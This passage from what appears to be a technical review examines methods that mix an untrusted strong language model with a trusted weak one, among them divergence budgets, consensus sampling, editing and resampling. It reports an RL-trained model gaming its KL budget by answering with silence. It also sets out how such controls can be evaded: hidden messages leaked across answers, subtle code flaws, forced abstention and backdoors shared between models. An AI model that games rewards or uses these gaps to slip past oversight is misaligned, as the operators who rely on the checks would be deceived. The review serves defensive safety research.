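Vyas and colleagues prove a stronger result for KL divergence when the log ratio is nearly the same for almost all answers. The bound is then similar to the one for max divergence, with a small added term for answers whose ratio falls outside the expected range. However, rare harmful answers are likely to be among those answers.

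### How Anchored Decoding spends its budget

Anchored Decoding, by He and colleagues, normally limits KL divergence from the weak model. For each token, it uses the distribution closest to p_S within that token's allowance. This distribution is a logit average, or weighted geometric mean, with a new weight *w* on the strong model for every token. If p_S is already within the allowance, *w* is 1 and the strong model's distribution is unchanged. If the allowance is zero, *w* is 0 and the token comes from the weak model's distribution. Otherwise, the program searches for the weight that uses up the allowance exactly. In the password example, an allowance of 0.77 nats would leave p_S unchanged, and one of 0.14 nats would give the models equal weight and lower the probability of md5 to 0.29.

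The strong model's weight falls as its prediction, p_S, becomes more extreme, so the limit on divergence from the weak model holds for any p_S. With a fixed weight, a very confident strong model can push the mixture past that limit.

The operator chooses an allowance of *k* nats per token, and the budget for the whole answer is *k* times its maximum length. Two adjustments determine how much is available at each token:

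- **Banking:** Unspent allowance carries over. The models agree about most tokens, so the strong model can save up for the places where they don't.
- **Prefix debt:** The program charges the budget before writing begins if the prompt looks like memorized text. The charge is the average of the five largest log ratios, ln(p_S/p_W), among the prompt's tokens, with negative values counted as zero.

The allowance at token *t* is then

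max(0, t × k − amount already spent − prefix debt).

Suppose *k* is 2 and the prefix debt is 5. The first two tokens have no allowance, so they come from the weak model. The third has an allowance of 1 nat, and if it uses 0.2, the fourth has 2.8.

Prefix debt works because copying tends to start early in an answer. The strong model assigns far higher probability than the weak one to some tokens in the opening of a famous novel, and a few words from the weak model may be enough to interrupt the memorized passage. The balance between copying and quality got worse when He and colleagues removed the debt, removed carryover, or let the strong model write freely until it had used the whole budget.

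A variant limits max divergence instead, replacing the geometric mean with the clipping rule described earlier and keeping the same system of allowances. In the experiments, it offered a better balance between copying and fluency but a worse one between copying and factual accuracy. He and colleagues prefer KL divergence because copyright infringement depends on substantial similarity between two works and rarely on a single token. This reasoning is sensible for copyright but does not apply to harms that a single token can cause.

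### What the experiments found

The main experiment paired Llama 3.1 70B with TinyComma. To measure copying, He and colleagues had the models continue passages from 16 copyrighted novels and combined six measures of overlap with the originals. To measure factual accuracy, they had the models write biographies and used web searches to check what share of the claims was supported. GPT-4.1 mini rated fluency from 1 to 5.

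Among settings that closed at least 75% of the gap in copying between the strong model and the weak one, Anchored Decoding's best result was a factuality score of 0.53 and a fluency score of 4.02. These are almost the same as the strong model's scores on its own, 0.52 and 4.04. The weak model scored 0.09 and 3.0.

That result corresponds to an allowance of 5 nats per token, or 1,000 nats over the maximum length of 200 tokens. The table shows how the scores changed with the allowance. The third column gives the average length of the longest run of words shared with the original novel.

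| Nats per token | Total budget | Longest shared run, in words | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 0 | 1.7 | 0.09 | 3.02 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 1.7 | 0.24 | 3.52 |
| 1 | 200 | 1.7 | 0.43 | 3.77 |
| 2 | 400 | 1.9 | 0.52 | 3.93 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 3.5 | 0.53 | 4.02 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 5.8 | 0.54 | 4.02 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 10.6 | 0.54 | 4.05 |
| Strong model alone | no limit | 10.7 | 0.52 | 4.04 |

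An allowance of 2 nats per token looks like the better choice because it kept copying close to the weak model's level with little loss of quality.

But the mathematical guarantee explains little of this success. Suppose the weak model typically gives each token of a protected passage a probability of 5%. A 200-token passage then has a probability of about e^-599, so a KL budget of 1,000 nats would allow the mixed model to copy it every time. A KL budget of 400 nats would still allow copying 67% of the time. A 400-nat budget would be meaningful here only as a limit on max-divergence, which would keep the probability below e^-199.

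The method probably works because the strong model cannot plan how to use the divergence it is allowed. Llama was not trained to get around the limit, and it reaches the limit wherever it has memorized a passage and therefore gives the next word a much higher probability than TinyComma does. A single changed word can then lead to a different continuation. In a test with the opening of Donna Tartt's *The Goldfinch*, the mixed model continued with more than a dozen of Tartt's own words when the limit was 15 nats per token, but wrote something original when it was 10.

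Anchored Decoding also preserved the strong model's ability to program. With a limit of 1.5 nats per token, the mixed model solved 48.8% of programming problems on the first attempt, compared with 50.6% for Llama and 1.8% for TinyComma. This is worrying for safety, because a limit that lets the strong model write working programs that the weak model almost never could is unlikely to stop it from writing a subtle flaw into one of them.

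### Two other ways to prevent copying

*Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (Abad, Donhauser and colleagues, 2024) introduces CP-Fuse, which combines two models of similar ability trained on different protected works. Like Anchored Decoding, it uses a weighted geometric mean with weights that change from token to token. It chooses the weights to minimize the larger of its divergences from the two models, including the divergence accumulated over the text so far. If that text is much more likely under one model, CP-Fuse shifts weight to the other until the divergences balance, or uses the other model alone for the next token. This makes a passage that only one model memorized harder to continue with each word.

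Abad and colleagues tested this on models they had deliberately overtrained on 3,000 examples each. In the 5% of its outputs that copied most, an overtrained code model reproduced an average of 2,489 consecutive characters from its own training examples. CP-Fuse reduced this average to 59. Averaging the logits with fixed, equal weights reduced it only to 342, which is good evidence that keeping track of earlier tokens matters.

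TokenSwap uses a much simpler rule. For 110 common words, such as "the", "of" and "because", it replaces the large model's probabilities with the small model's. All other words keep the large model's probabilities. Memorized passages are full of common words, and choosing a different word in place of any of them can stop the copying.

He and colleagues also tried both methods with TinyComma and Llama. At the same level of protection, TokenSwap scored 0.44 for factuality and 3.77 for fluency, while CP-Fuse scored 0.20 and 3.21. The comparison is somewhat unfair to CP-Fuse, which is designed for two equally capable models and has no setting for how much divergence to allow. TokenSwap has a more basic limitation as a safety measure, because the words that make an answer harmful are unlikely to be on its list.

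### From copied passages to single decisions

A divergence limit is unusually well suited to preventing copying, because a long passage contains many words that a model without access to it would be unlikely to guess, and their log ratios add up. A harmful decision, by contrast, may require only one unusual word. The table shows how much divergence m needs to produce various outputs with certainty, calculated as the logarithm of one over the weak model's probability of each output.

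| Output | Probability under the weak model | Divergence needed, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| A bad choice the weak model makes one time in ten | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| A flawed line it writes one time in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |
| A particular 16-digit number, if every digit is equally likely | 10^-16 | 37 |
| A 200-token passage, at 5% per token | e^-599 | 599 |

Vyas and colleagues make a similar point about privacy. Leaking a few bits of information about a person's medical diagnosis can seriously violate their privacy, whereas copyright doesn't protect a few words. A limit of several hundred nats can therefore be reasonable for copyright but far too high for privacy or computer security.

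A small budget can still be useful, because good advice can also depend on a single choice. Suppose a doctor asks which of two drugs to prescribe, and the weak model gives each a probability of one half. The strong model can select the better drug with a divergence of 0.69 nats and leave the wording of the answer to the weak model. Selecting the wrong drug would require the same divergence, so the limit restricts how much the strong model can change the output but not whether the change helps or harms.

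One could also forbid every token outside the top 98% of the weak model's probability mass. Unlike a KL budget, this would block many rare words outright, but it would not block a harmful answer made of ordinary words, such as "approve" in place of "reject".

Per-answer budgets also add up over many answers. Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can satisfy near access-freeness and still copy text word for word. In one construction, a user who sends a fixed series of prompts recovers *k* bits of the training data from each answer. At 10 bits per answer, recovering a text containing 5,000 bits of information would take 500 prompts. In another, Vyas and colleagues' main algorithm reproduces a protected text when the prompt contains only the text's ideas and none of its wording. Both results show what the definition permits in the worst case, and Cohen acknowledges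 that the method may still be useful in practice. But an AI agent can write thousands of messages during one job, and a limit on each message would not stop it from revealing a secret piece by piece, so the budget would have to cover the whole job.

### When the weak model is only an imitation

Every bound above requires the weak model to give the harm a low probability. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the weak model may not do this, even if it learned only from people who would never cause the harm.

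Their argument concerns reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn a high score. Developers commonly limit the model's KL divergence from a base model that imitates human writing, hoping to keep its behavior recognizably human. However, the base model only estimates what people would do, and in an unfamiliar situation a careful estimate must give some probability to things people would never do. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the base model gives it a probability of 1%. If the new model matches the base model and also takes the action 1% of the time, its divergence from the base model is zero, but its divergence from people is infinite.

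The formal result uses an idealized predictor that considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its data and gives shorter programs more weight. The proof has three main steps:

1. For any program that predicts human behavior well, there is another that makes the same predictions until some new event happens, and then switches to whatever earns the highest score.
2. The second program is longer only by the instructions for recognizing the event and pursuing the score. If these are short, the predictor gives the second program a reasonable share of the first one's weight.
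3. The event has never happened before, so past data can't distinguish the two programs, and the predictor has to take the switch seriously.

Switching therefore increases the KL divergence by at most roughly the length of those extra instructions. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before remain possible.

Cohen and colleagues tested whether a real model behaves similarly. They used Mixtral 8x7B, a base model without reinforcement learning, to write a conversation between a teacher and a student. They trained a second model to write the teacher's lines, with more reward when a classifier rated the student's replies as more positive. Its KL budget was 10 or 20 nats per 256-token episode.

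With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and the teacher could get many such replies by staying silent. The first few silences used up much of the budget, but after that Mixtral itself assigned a high probability to more silence, so further silences used little of it. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same thing less consistently. GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred conversations written by Mixtral alone to those from the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time, and to those from the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time.

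A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a probability ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence, so this behavior was probably much more likely under the base model than among the people whose writing it learned from. Lengthening the episodes without changing the total divergence budget did not make the silences less frequent, and at 20 nats it made them more frequent, so the total budget matters more than the average per token.

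Switching to max divergence would not solve this problem. If near-constant silence uses no more than about 20 nats, Mixtral alone must give it a probability of at least roughly e^-20, so a max-divergence budget of that size would permit it too. The budgets in this experiment were also far smaller than the 1,000 nats in the best Anchored Decoding result. However, the teacher learned to exploit its budget, and an ordinary strong model has no chance to learn this if developers add the limit only after training. The objection is therefore strongest for a model that trains under the limit or whose maker planned for it.

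Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their idealized predictor is unrealistic. Their experiment supports the claim that simple, unhuman behavior can use little of the KL budget, but it does not test whether the highest-scoring behavior is generally simple. They also don't recommend abandoning KL divergence. A limit on total variation distance would be worse, because a model could use its whole allowance on the highest-scoring actions, even if a perfectly trustworthy reference model would never take them. A finite KL budget at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the reference model.

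One proposed remedy is to replace the base model with a more pessimistic one, which gives each action the lowest probability it has under any of several plausible explanations of human behavior. If one of the explanations is correct, the pessimistic model never makes an action more probable than it is for the people themselves, so a limit on divergence from this model is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the people. When the explanations disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the model asks a person for help.

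Nobody knows how to build such a model efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to rely on such a group where a mistake could be catastrophic unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities.

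## What changes when whole answers are edited or redrawn?

When the weak model edits or judges a whole answer, it reads the complete text instead of a fragment. Redrawing doubtful answers can also keep the divergence of the whole answer to a few nats, far below the limits that token-level methods usually need. However, the sampler often returns nothing, because two language models rarely give a long text similar probabilities.

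### What the weak model reads, and when it acts

In editing, the strong model writes a draft and the weak, trusted model changes it. In resampling, the program discards a doubtful draft and draws another. AI control researchers, who study how to use models that may be untrustworthy, have examined both methods.

| Method | What the weak model reads | When it acts | What a strong disagreement leads to |
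|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level mixing | The prompt and the answer so far | Before each token | A different token |
| Editing | The prompt and the whole draft | After the draft | A changed draft |
| Resampling | The whole draft, usually with the prompt | After the draft | A new draft or no answer |

When the system waits for the whole draft, the user cannot read the answer as the model writes it, and each rejected draft wastes all of its tokens.

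Combining probabilities over whole answers instead of token by token also changes which answers the mixture favors. Chan, Liu and colleagues showed this with the small model GPT-2 in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026). They wanted completions that were likely after both "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", so they multiplied the probabilities from the two prompts. Multiplying token by token favored bland endings such as "a great guy", while multiplying the probabilities of whole completions favored names such as Carl Sagan. The whole-completion scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's own probabilities after "My favorite physicist and author is", compared with only 0.09 for the token-level scores.

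Rescaling causes the difference. After each token, a token-level rule rescales the combined probabilities to add up to 1, which discards the information about how little the two distributions overlapped. The rule therefore doesn't penalize an opening that is likely under both distributions, even if no continuation of it is likely under both.

### Editing depends on recognizing the problem

*Aligner* (2024) describes a separate model, as small as 2 billion parameters, that rewrites larger models' answers. Its corrections lengthened GPT-4's answers by about 60% on average, often by adding warnings, and shortened Llama 2 70B's by about 26%. *Stream Aligner* (2025) applies the same idea one sentence at a time. The smaller model copies a good sentence or rewrites a bad one, and the larger model continues from the corrected text, so an early error is less likely to affect the rest.

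*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) splits the work between a router and six editors. The router sorts a finished answer into one of six categories, such as violence or social bias, and passes it to the editor for that category. If the router detects no harm, the user gets the original answer. The router scored above 80% on F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms. The router and editors are small add-ons to the model that wrote the answer, so they are fast but may share its backdoors.

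Editing doesn't provide a guarantee like the one from limiting max divergence. If the editor copies every draft it classifies as acceptable, those drafts stay as likely as they were under the strong model, no matter how unlikely the weak model was to write them. A security hole that the editor fails to detect therefore reaches the user. Rewriting every draft would help against secret messages because paraphrasing often destroys them, but Kalai and colleagues note that some survive.

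### Redrawing with one trusted model

A program can instead compare the two models' probabilities for the finished draft. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, use this to keep a chatbot on its subject. Their method, VALID, has the strong model write an answer *y* and accepts it if

log₂(p_S(y) / p_W(y)) ≤ k × N,

where N is the answer's length in tokens and *k* is a threshold in bits per token. Otherwise the program tries again, and after T failures it declines to answer.

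An answer y can pass only if p_S(y) is at most 2^(kN) × p_W(y), and it has at most T chances to appear. Its final probability is therefore at most T × 2^(kN) × p_W(y). The weak model scores the answer without reading the prompt, so the bound holds for every prompt, including one written to manipulate the strong model.

Emde and colleagues tested this on medical questions with Llama 3 8B and a weak model of 184 million parameters. They set the threshold so that no answer in a collection of off-topic answers could have a probability above one in 100,000. This lowered the benchmark score from 73.4% to 66.7%, and a limit of one in 10 billion lowered it to 47.7%. A question counted as correct only if the strong model chose the right option and the rule would have accepted the reference answer.

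The limit applies to each off-topic answer separately, so the combined probability of many wordings of the same bad advice could still be high. The weak model was also too limited to reliably distinguish a sentence from its opposite, and because it did not take the prompt as input, it could accept "Once a year" as an answer to how often one should shower. Emde and colleagues say the method probably cannot align a model, as opposed to keeping it from discussing other subjects. They also fine-tuned the weak model on the strong model's answers, which would be unwise if those answers might contain hidden behavior.

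### How consensus sampling works

Consensus sampling, by Kalai and colleagues, does not require the operator to know which model is trustworthy. It takes *k* models, an assumed number *s* of safe ones, and a maximum number of rounds R. Each round has three steps:

1. The program picks a model at random, and that model writes a complete answer.
2. Every model computes its own probability for that answer.
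3. The program accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest of these values divided by the average of all *k*.

If R rounds pass without an acceptance, the program abstains, meaning that it returns no answer.

Suppose there are three models and *s* is 2. The models might give an ordinary answer probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 in a million. The two smallest average 1.5 and all three average 2, so the program accepts the answer with probability 1.5/2, or 75%. If the third model has hidden a message in its answer, it might give that answer a probability of 3,000 in a million while the others give it 1 and 2. The average of all three is then 1,001, and the chance of acceptance falls to 1.5/1,001, or about 0.15%.

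The guarantee is that the probability of a harmful answer is at most R times the average for the safest *s* models. To prove it, consider one particular answer *y*:

1. A round draws *y* with a probability equal to the average over all *k* models. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that average, so the round returns *y* with probability g(y), the average of the *s* smallest values.
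2. Over R rounds, the probability of returning *y* is at most R × g(y).
3. For any *s* models, the average probability they give *y* is at least g(y), because g(y) uses the *s* smallest values.
4. Adding this up over a set U of harmful answers, and choosing the *s* models least likely to produce anything in U, gives

m(U) ≤ R × (average of p_i(U) over the safest *s* models).

This bound holds for any kind of harm, as does the bound from a cap on the probability ratio. To defeat the guarantee with a backdoor, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than *k* − *s* models. Kalai and colleagues expect less protection against jailbreaks, since one jailbreak often works on many models.

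Let Z be the sum of g(y) over all possible answers y, which is the chance that a round returns anything. The R rounds are independent, so the program abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R. Adding rounds makes abstention less likely but weakens the guarantee. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can improve on this trade-off in the worst case.

### How much of a secret can get through?

Consensus sampling also limits secret messages to log₂(R + 1) bits per answer, or about 3.5 bits when R is 10. The proof replaces the sampler with a two-step procedure that has exactly the same output distribution. First, the safe models alone write R answers. Then someone who knows everything about the unsafe models uses a suitable random rule to return one of those answers or none. The unsafe models can therefore influence the output only through a choice among R + 1 options, which carries at most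 log₂(R + 1) bits.

The limit covers only information beyond what the safe models would themselves reveal. Like the per-answer budgets for copyright, it also adds up over many answers, so 20 answers could in principle convey a random 20-digit number (about 67 bits). Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open how to extend the method to long interactions and AI agents.

### The case of two models

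With one strong model and one weak one, *s* has to be 1, so the average of the *s* smallest probabilities is the smaller of the two. Any answer the program returns therefore follows a distribution proportional to min(p_S(y), p_W(y)). Z is the overlap of the two models, which also gives the acceptance rate in speculative decoding.

In the password example, the overlap is 0.5 and md5 has a final probability of 0.2. With R at 10, the program abstains about one time in a thousand. The guarantee only caps md5's probability at 10 × 0.1, or 1, which is no restriction. The actual probability is only twice the weak model's 0.1, because the factor can never exceed 1/Z.

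The guarantee is much more useful for rare harms. It makes any harmful answer at most ten times as probable as under the weak model, which corresponds to a max divergence of 2.3 nats for the whole answer. The best result for Anchored Decoding used a budget of 1,000 nats.

Longer answers are more difficult because the overlap between the two models can shrink as steps are added. The overlap is never more than the Bhattacharyya coefficient, the sum over all outcomes of √(p_S × p_W), because the smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product. *Information from coincidences* (Balsubramani, 2026) proves that the negative logarithm of a generalized version of this coefficient adds up over independent steps, so the coefficients, which are at most 1, multiply.

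A coefficient of 0.99 represents a small disagreement, such as one model giving two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each while the other gives them 0.64 and 0.36. But over 200 independent tokens, each with a coefficient of 0.99, the product falls to about 0.13. The program with R at 10 must then abstain at least (1 − 0.13)^10, or about 24%, of the time. If the overlap were about 0.009, the smallest value compatible with that product, the program would abstain 91% of the time.

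| Tokens | Highest possible overlap | Lowest possible abstention rate, R = 10 | Fewest rounds needed to answer half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 24% | 5 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 94% | 106 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 99.96% | about 16,000 |

Tokens in real text are not independent, which may increase the overlap between two models. The models may punctuate differently, but once an answer has followed one style for a few sentences, both will probably continue it. Even so, Kalai and colleagues regard low overlap as a crucial limitation, citing experiments by Vyas and colleagues that found little overlap between language models trained in the same way on different data. A strong and a weak model will usually differ more than those models did. The method is better suited to short, constrained outputs such as yes-or-no decisions and chemical formulas.

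Operators can also loosen the rule by multiplying the acceptance probability by 2^L, up to a maximum of 1, as Kalai and colleagues describe. This can make abstention much rarer without adding rounds, but it also multiplies the limit on risk by 2^L and lets through about L more bits of a secret.

### Why an untrustworthy model can force abstention

When *s* is 1, either model can block an answer by giving it a very low probability. If the strong model writes only answers that the weak model never would, the two don't overlap and the program returns nothing. The guarantee still holds because abstaining counts as safe, but the system is useless. The method cannot prevent this with two models.

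A majority of safe models prevents this. Suppose that two of three models are safe, the overlap between those two is 0.2, and *s* is 2. For any answer, the unsafe model may give the smallest of the three probabilities, but the second smallest is always at least as large as the lower of the two safe models' probabilities. Z is therefore at least 0.1, so when R is 10 the program abstains at most 35% of the time, whatever the unsafe model does.

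### What the experiments tested

Kalai and colleagues ran two experiments, neither of them on text. The first used strings of 64 random bits. One safe source produced ones and zeros equally often, and a second produced ones 52% of the time. An unsafe source fixed between 1 and 16 of the bits to encode a secret. Across 20,000 trials per setting, consensus sampling suppressed long secrets more than short ones. This was expected, because a one-bit secret appears by chance half the time, which leaves little to suppress. The two safe sources had an overlap of roughly 0.87, far higher than two language models would have on a long answer.

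The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images from tokens. For each of 30 prompts, two sources were ordinary samples from the model, and the third hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in its image. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 doctored images.

| Method | Returned nothing | Returned a doctored image |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a source at random | 0% | 33% |
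| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 23% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 10% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% | 0% |

With only 30 prompts, these zeros are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 12%. The test was also easy. Both safe sources were the same model, so their overlap was perfect, and the unsafe source gave its own image a probability of 1 and every other image 0. Z is exactly 0.5 here, which predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, broadly in line with the results. Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check, and it confirms that the mechanism works on real image models. It didn't test how often the method would abstain on long answers from two different language models.

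Chan and colleagues provide some evidence on text by sampling from what they call the "minimum" ensemble, the distribution that consensus sampling uses when *s* is 1. Their method generates ten partial answers in parallel and repeatedly gives more weight to the ones on which the two distributions agree. They mostly combined two prompts for the same model, which makes the overlap unusually high. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy at sorting words rose from 37.1% with the better prompt alone to 43.2% with both combined, so requiring agreement does not have to reduce quality. The method always returns an answer, but it only approximates the intended distribution, and they did not test it for safety.

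### Does Reliable Consensus Sampling remove the need to abstain?

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. It runs R rounds of ordinary consensus sampling, and if it rejects every answer, it enters a "trace phase" to choose one of them to return. It takes the *s* rejected answers with the highest acceptance probabilities (or all of them, if R is smaller than *s*). For each, it adds up the *k* − *s* largest probabilities that the models gave it, and it returns the answer with the highest total.

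In the headline result, the "safe rate" rose from 20% to 83%. This rate is the share of runs whose final answer came from a safe model, so each abstention by the original method counts as a failure. The table separates abstentions from answers written by unsafe models, which make up the rest.

| Unsafe models | Method | Answer from a safe model | No answer | Answer from an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
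| Fewer than half | Original | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
| | Reliable | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Half | Original | 15.8% | 72.5% | 11.7% |
| | Reliable | 81.5% | 0% | 18.5% |
| Colluding | Original | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| | Reliable | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

When fewer than half of the models were unsafe, the new method returned an unsafe model's answer more than twice as often as the original did. But among the answers users received, the share from unsafe models fell from 28% to 17%, and with colluding models it fell from 91% to 32%. The new method is therefore better if users need some answer, and worse if a bad answer does more harm than none. The researchers simulated the unsafe models by perturbing the probabilities of safe ones, and they recorded which model wrote each answer without checking whether the answer was harmful.

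The trace phase can also favor the wrong answer. An ordinary long answer has a tiny probability under every model, but a model that always writes the same thing gives its answer a probability close to 1. If the new method were applied to Kalai and colleagues' image experiment with R at 2, it would enter the trace phase 25% of the time. Both rejected images would then be candidates, and the method would choose a doctored one whenever it was among them. The user would receive a doctored image about 22% of the time, compared with almost never under the original method.

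The paper's proof gives a limit on risk of

R × (average risk of the safe models) + (1 − Z)^R × (risk in the trace phase),

and treats the second term as negligible for large R because Z is above zero. But a positive Z can still be extremely small. In the 500-token example with R at 10, (1 − Z)^R is at least 0.94, so the limit is hardly better than the risk of the trace phase itself. Making that term small would take several hundred rounds, which would weaken the first term by the same factor. Kalai and colleagues had already proved that any sampler that never abstains has a worst-case risk factor of at least 1/Z, which is about 150 in this example. The paper's safety property also requires fewer than half of the models to be unsafe, so it does not cover one suspect strong model paired with one trusted weak one.

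Another addition is a feedback step. If someone later judges an answer unsafe, the system handles similar prompts without the model that gave that answer the highest probability. This step correctly identified unsafe models about 90% of the time, but it works only if someone eventually recognizes the bad answer, which may never happen if the answer contains a hidden message or a subtle flaw.

An operator who already knows to trust the weak model can avoid abstaining more simply, by letting that model answer whenever consensus sampling returns nothing. This adds at most the weak model's own risk, so a harmful answer is at most R + 1 times as probable as under the weak model alone. The lower limit of 1/Z does not apply here, because it assumes that either model might be the unsafe one. A strong model that forces abstention can then reduce only the quality of the answers. But in the 500-token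 example, the weak model would write at least 94% of them.

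## How safe is the weak model itself?

The weak model usually isn't safe enough for mixing to rule out common faults such as insecure code. All the bounds described so far start from the weak model's probability of causing a harm, so they can't guarantee a lower rate than it already has. They are much more useful against rare harms, but only if the two models don't share the flaw. Testing cannot confirm a failure rate as low as one in a billion answers.

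### When staying close permits insecure code

Small models often write insecure code, although the measured rate depends heavily on the tasks. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave seven models 500 prompts each and found vulnerabilities in 48.4% to 62.4% of the outputs. Two compact models, Gemini 2.5 Flash (48.4%) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (49.2%), had the lowest rates. *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios* (Ma, Ma et al., 2026) tested eight models on vague, incomplete or risky requests like those developers actually make. All eight, including the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, wrote vulnerable code more than 56% of the time.

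Suppose Claude Haiku 4.5 is the weak model and a ratio cap keeps every outcome at most twice as probable as it is under that model. The mixed model could still write insecure code for up to 98.4% of the prompts in *Broken by Default*. Capping each token's probability ratio at two would give an even weaker guarantee, because the ratios can multiply over the program.

An average rate can also mislead, because the bound depends on the weak model's probability for the particular prompt. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 119 programming tasks, checking whether each program worked and whether it withstood an attack. In tasks that required verifying a digital signature, 73% of the working Go programs were vulnerable, but only 4% of the working Python programs were. Python's library requires the programmer to name the signing algorithm,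 which prevents the mistake. The table shows what a cap on the whole answer would permit if the weak model had these rates, with a much rarer flaw for comparison.

| Flaw | Rate under the weak model | Highest rate with a cap of 2 | Highest rate with a cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature flaw in Go | 73% | 100% | 100% |
| Signature flaw in Python | 4% | 8% | 40% |
| Rare flaw | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

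These are upper limits, and a strong model that writes secure code would usually keep the mixture well below them. But an operator who distrusts the strong model can't assume it will do so. The cap gives much better protection against an unusual flaw, such as a login page that accepts a secret password, because a weak model would hardly ever write one by accident.

Mixing may add ordinary flaws while it suppresses hidden ones. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared compact models with the flagships from the same developers. In eight of the nine comparisons with a statistically significant difference, the compact model had the larger gap between how often its code worked and how often it was also secure. Thirteen other comparisons showed no significant difference.

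An operator can try to improve the weak model by asking it for secure code. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) gave models ten attempts at each of the same 119 tasks. An instruction to write secure code raised the share of tasks with at least one working and secure program from 43.7% to 57.1% for Qwen3-8B, but left it at 30.3% for Gemma3-4B. Larger models don't reliably follow such instructions either. *SecureForge* (Einstein, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked frontier models for secure code and still found vulnerabilities 23% of the time. In 12.7% of cases the code was vulnerable but passed its unit tests, so functional tests alone would make a weak model look safer than it is.

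### Do the two models share a flaw?

Comparing two models exposes a flaw only if they don't share it. CLEANGEN replaces tokens that the strong model gives a much higher probability than the weak model does, and it can still work when the weak model has a different backdoor. Li and colleagues tested this with three backdoored models, using each in turn to check the other two. The attack success rate was 0% in four of the six pairings, 4% in one and 5% in the other.

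The CLEANGEN paper left out pairings in which both models had the same backdoor, and it acknowledges that the method relies on this not happening. If both models give the attacker's word a probability of 0.99, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and CLEANGEN accepts the word. Averaging leaves the probability at 0.99, and a limit on divergence between the models has no effect. The operator would see no warning, because the models agree.

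Models can also share a flaw that nobody planted. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that nearly all of their models failed to remove line breaks when writing a message to a log, which lets an attacker forge log entries. The seven model families came from seven developers, so choosing a weak model from another company would not have helped.

An older weak model can help when a flaw appears only in newer models' code. In one search task, earlier models wrote code that matched the user's text literally. The newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek wrote code that treated the text as a search pattern, which lets an attacker submit a pattern that ties up the computer. A weak model from an earlier generation would probably give the flawed code a lower probability.

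The chance that both models share a flaw can easily matter more than the rest of the calculation. Suppose the weak model produces some harm once in a billion answers if it lacks the strong model's flaw, and the cap lets the mixture make any whole answer at most 10 times as likely as the weak model would. Without a shared flaw, the mixture then produces that harm at most once in 100 million answers. But if there is a 1% chance that both models have the flaw, the overall risk could be about 1%, and a tighter cap would hardly reduce it.

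### Which models pass traits to each other?

Two models can acquire the same flaw if one learns from the other's output. Cloud and colleagues showed that this can happen even when the output is unrelated to the trait, but they worked with traits such as a fondness for owls. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues later transferred a backdoor. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then trained a student on the teacher's number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. The student answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and none with male names. Both models were versions of Qwen3.5-9B.

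Results are mixed when the teacher and student are different models. Three groups had a teacher model with a favorite animal write number sequences, then trained student models on them. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave two students the same million sequences from a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested Qwen and OLMo models, with each serving as teacher to the other. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of students, mostly very small ones, and counted a transfer when a student favored the animal more than every comparison student did.

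| Teacher and student | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Both Qwen2.5 7B | Student names cats in 57–80% of answers | *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Llama 3.1 8B | Student names cats in a few percent of answers, up from 0 in 1,000 | *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* |
| OLMo and Qwen, either direction | No transfer | *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* |
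| Same Pythia model | Transfer in 97% of runs, with a median rise of 35 percentage points | Tang and colleagues |
| Pythia 160M and 410M, either direction | Transfer in 18% of runs, with a median rise of 1.9 points | Tang and colleagues |
| Pythia and OLMo, either direction | Transfer in 14% of runs, with a median rise of 2.5 points | Tang and colleagues |

(The medians cover only the runs that showed a transfer.)

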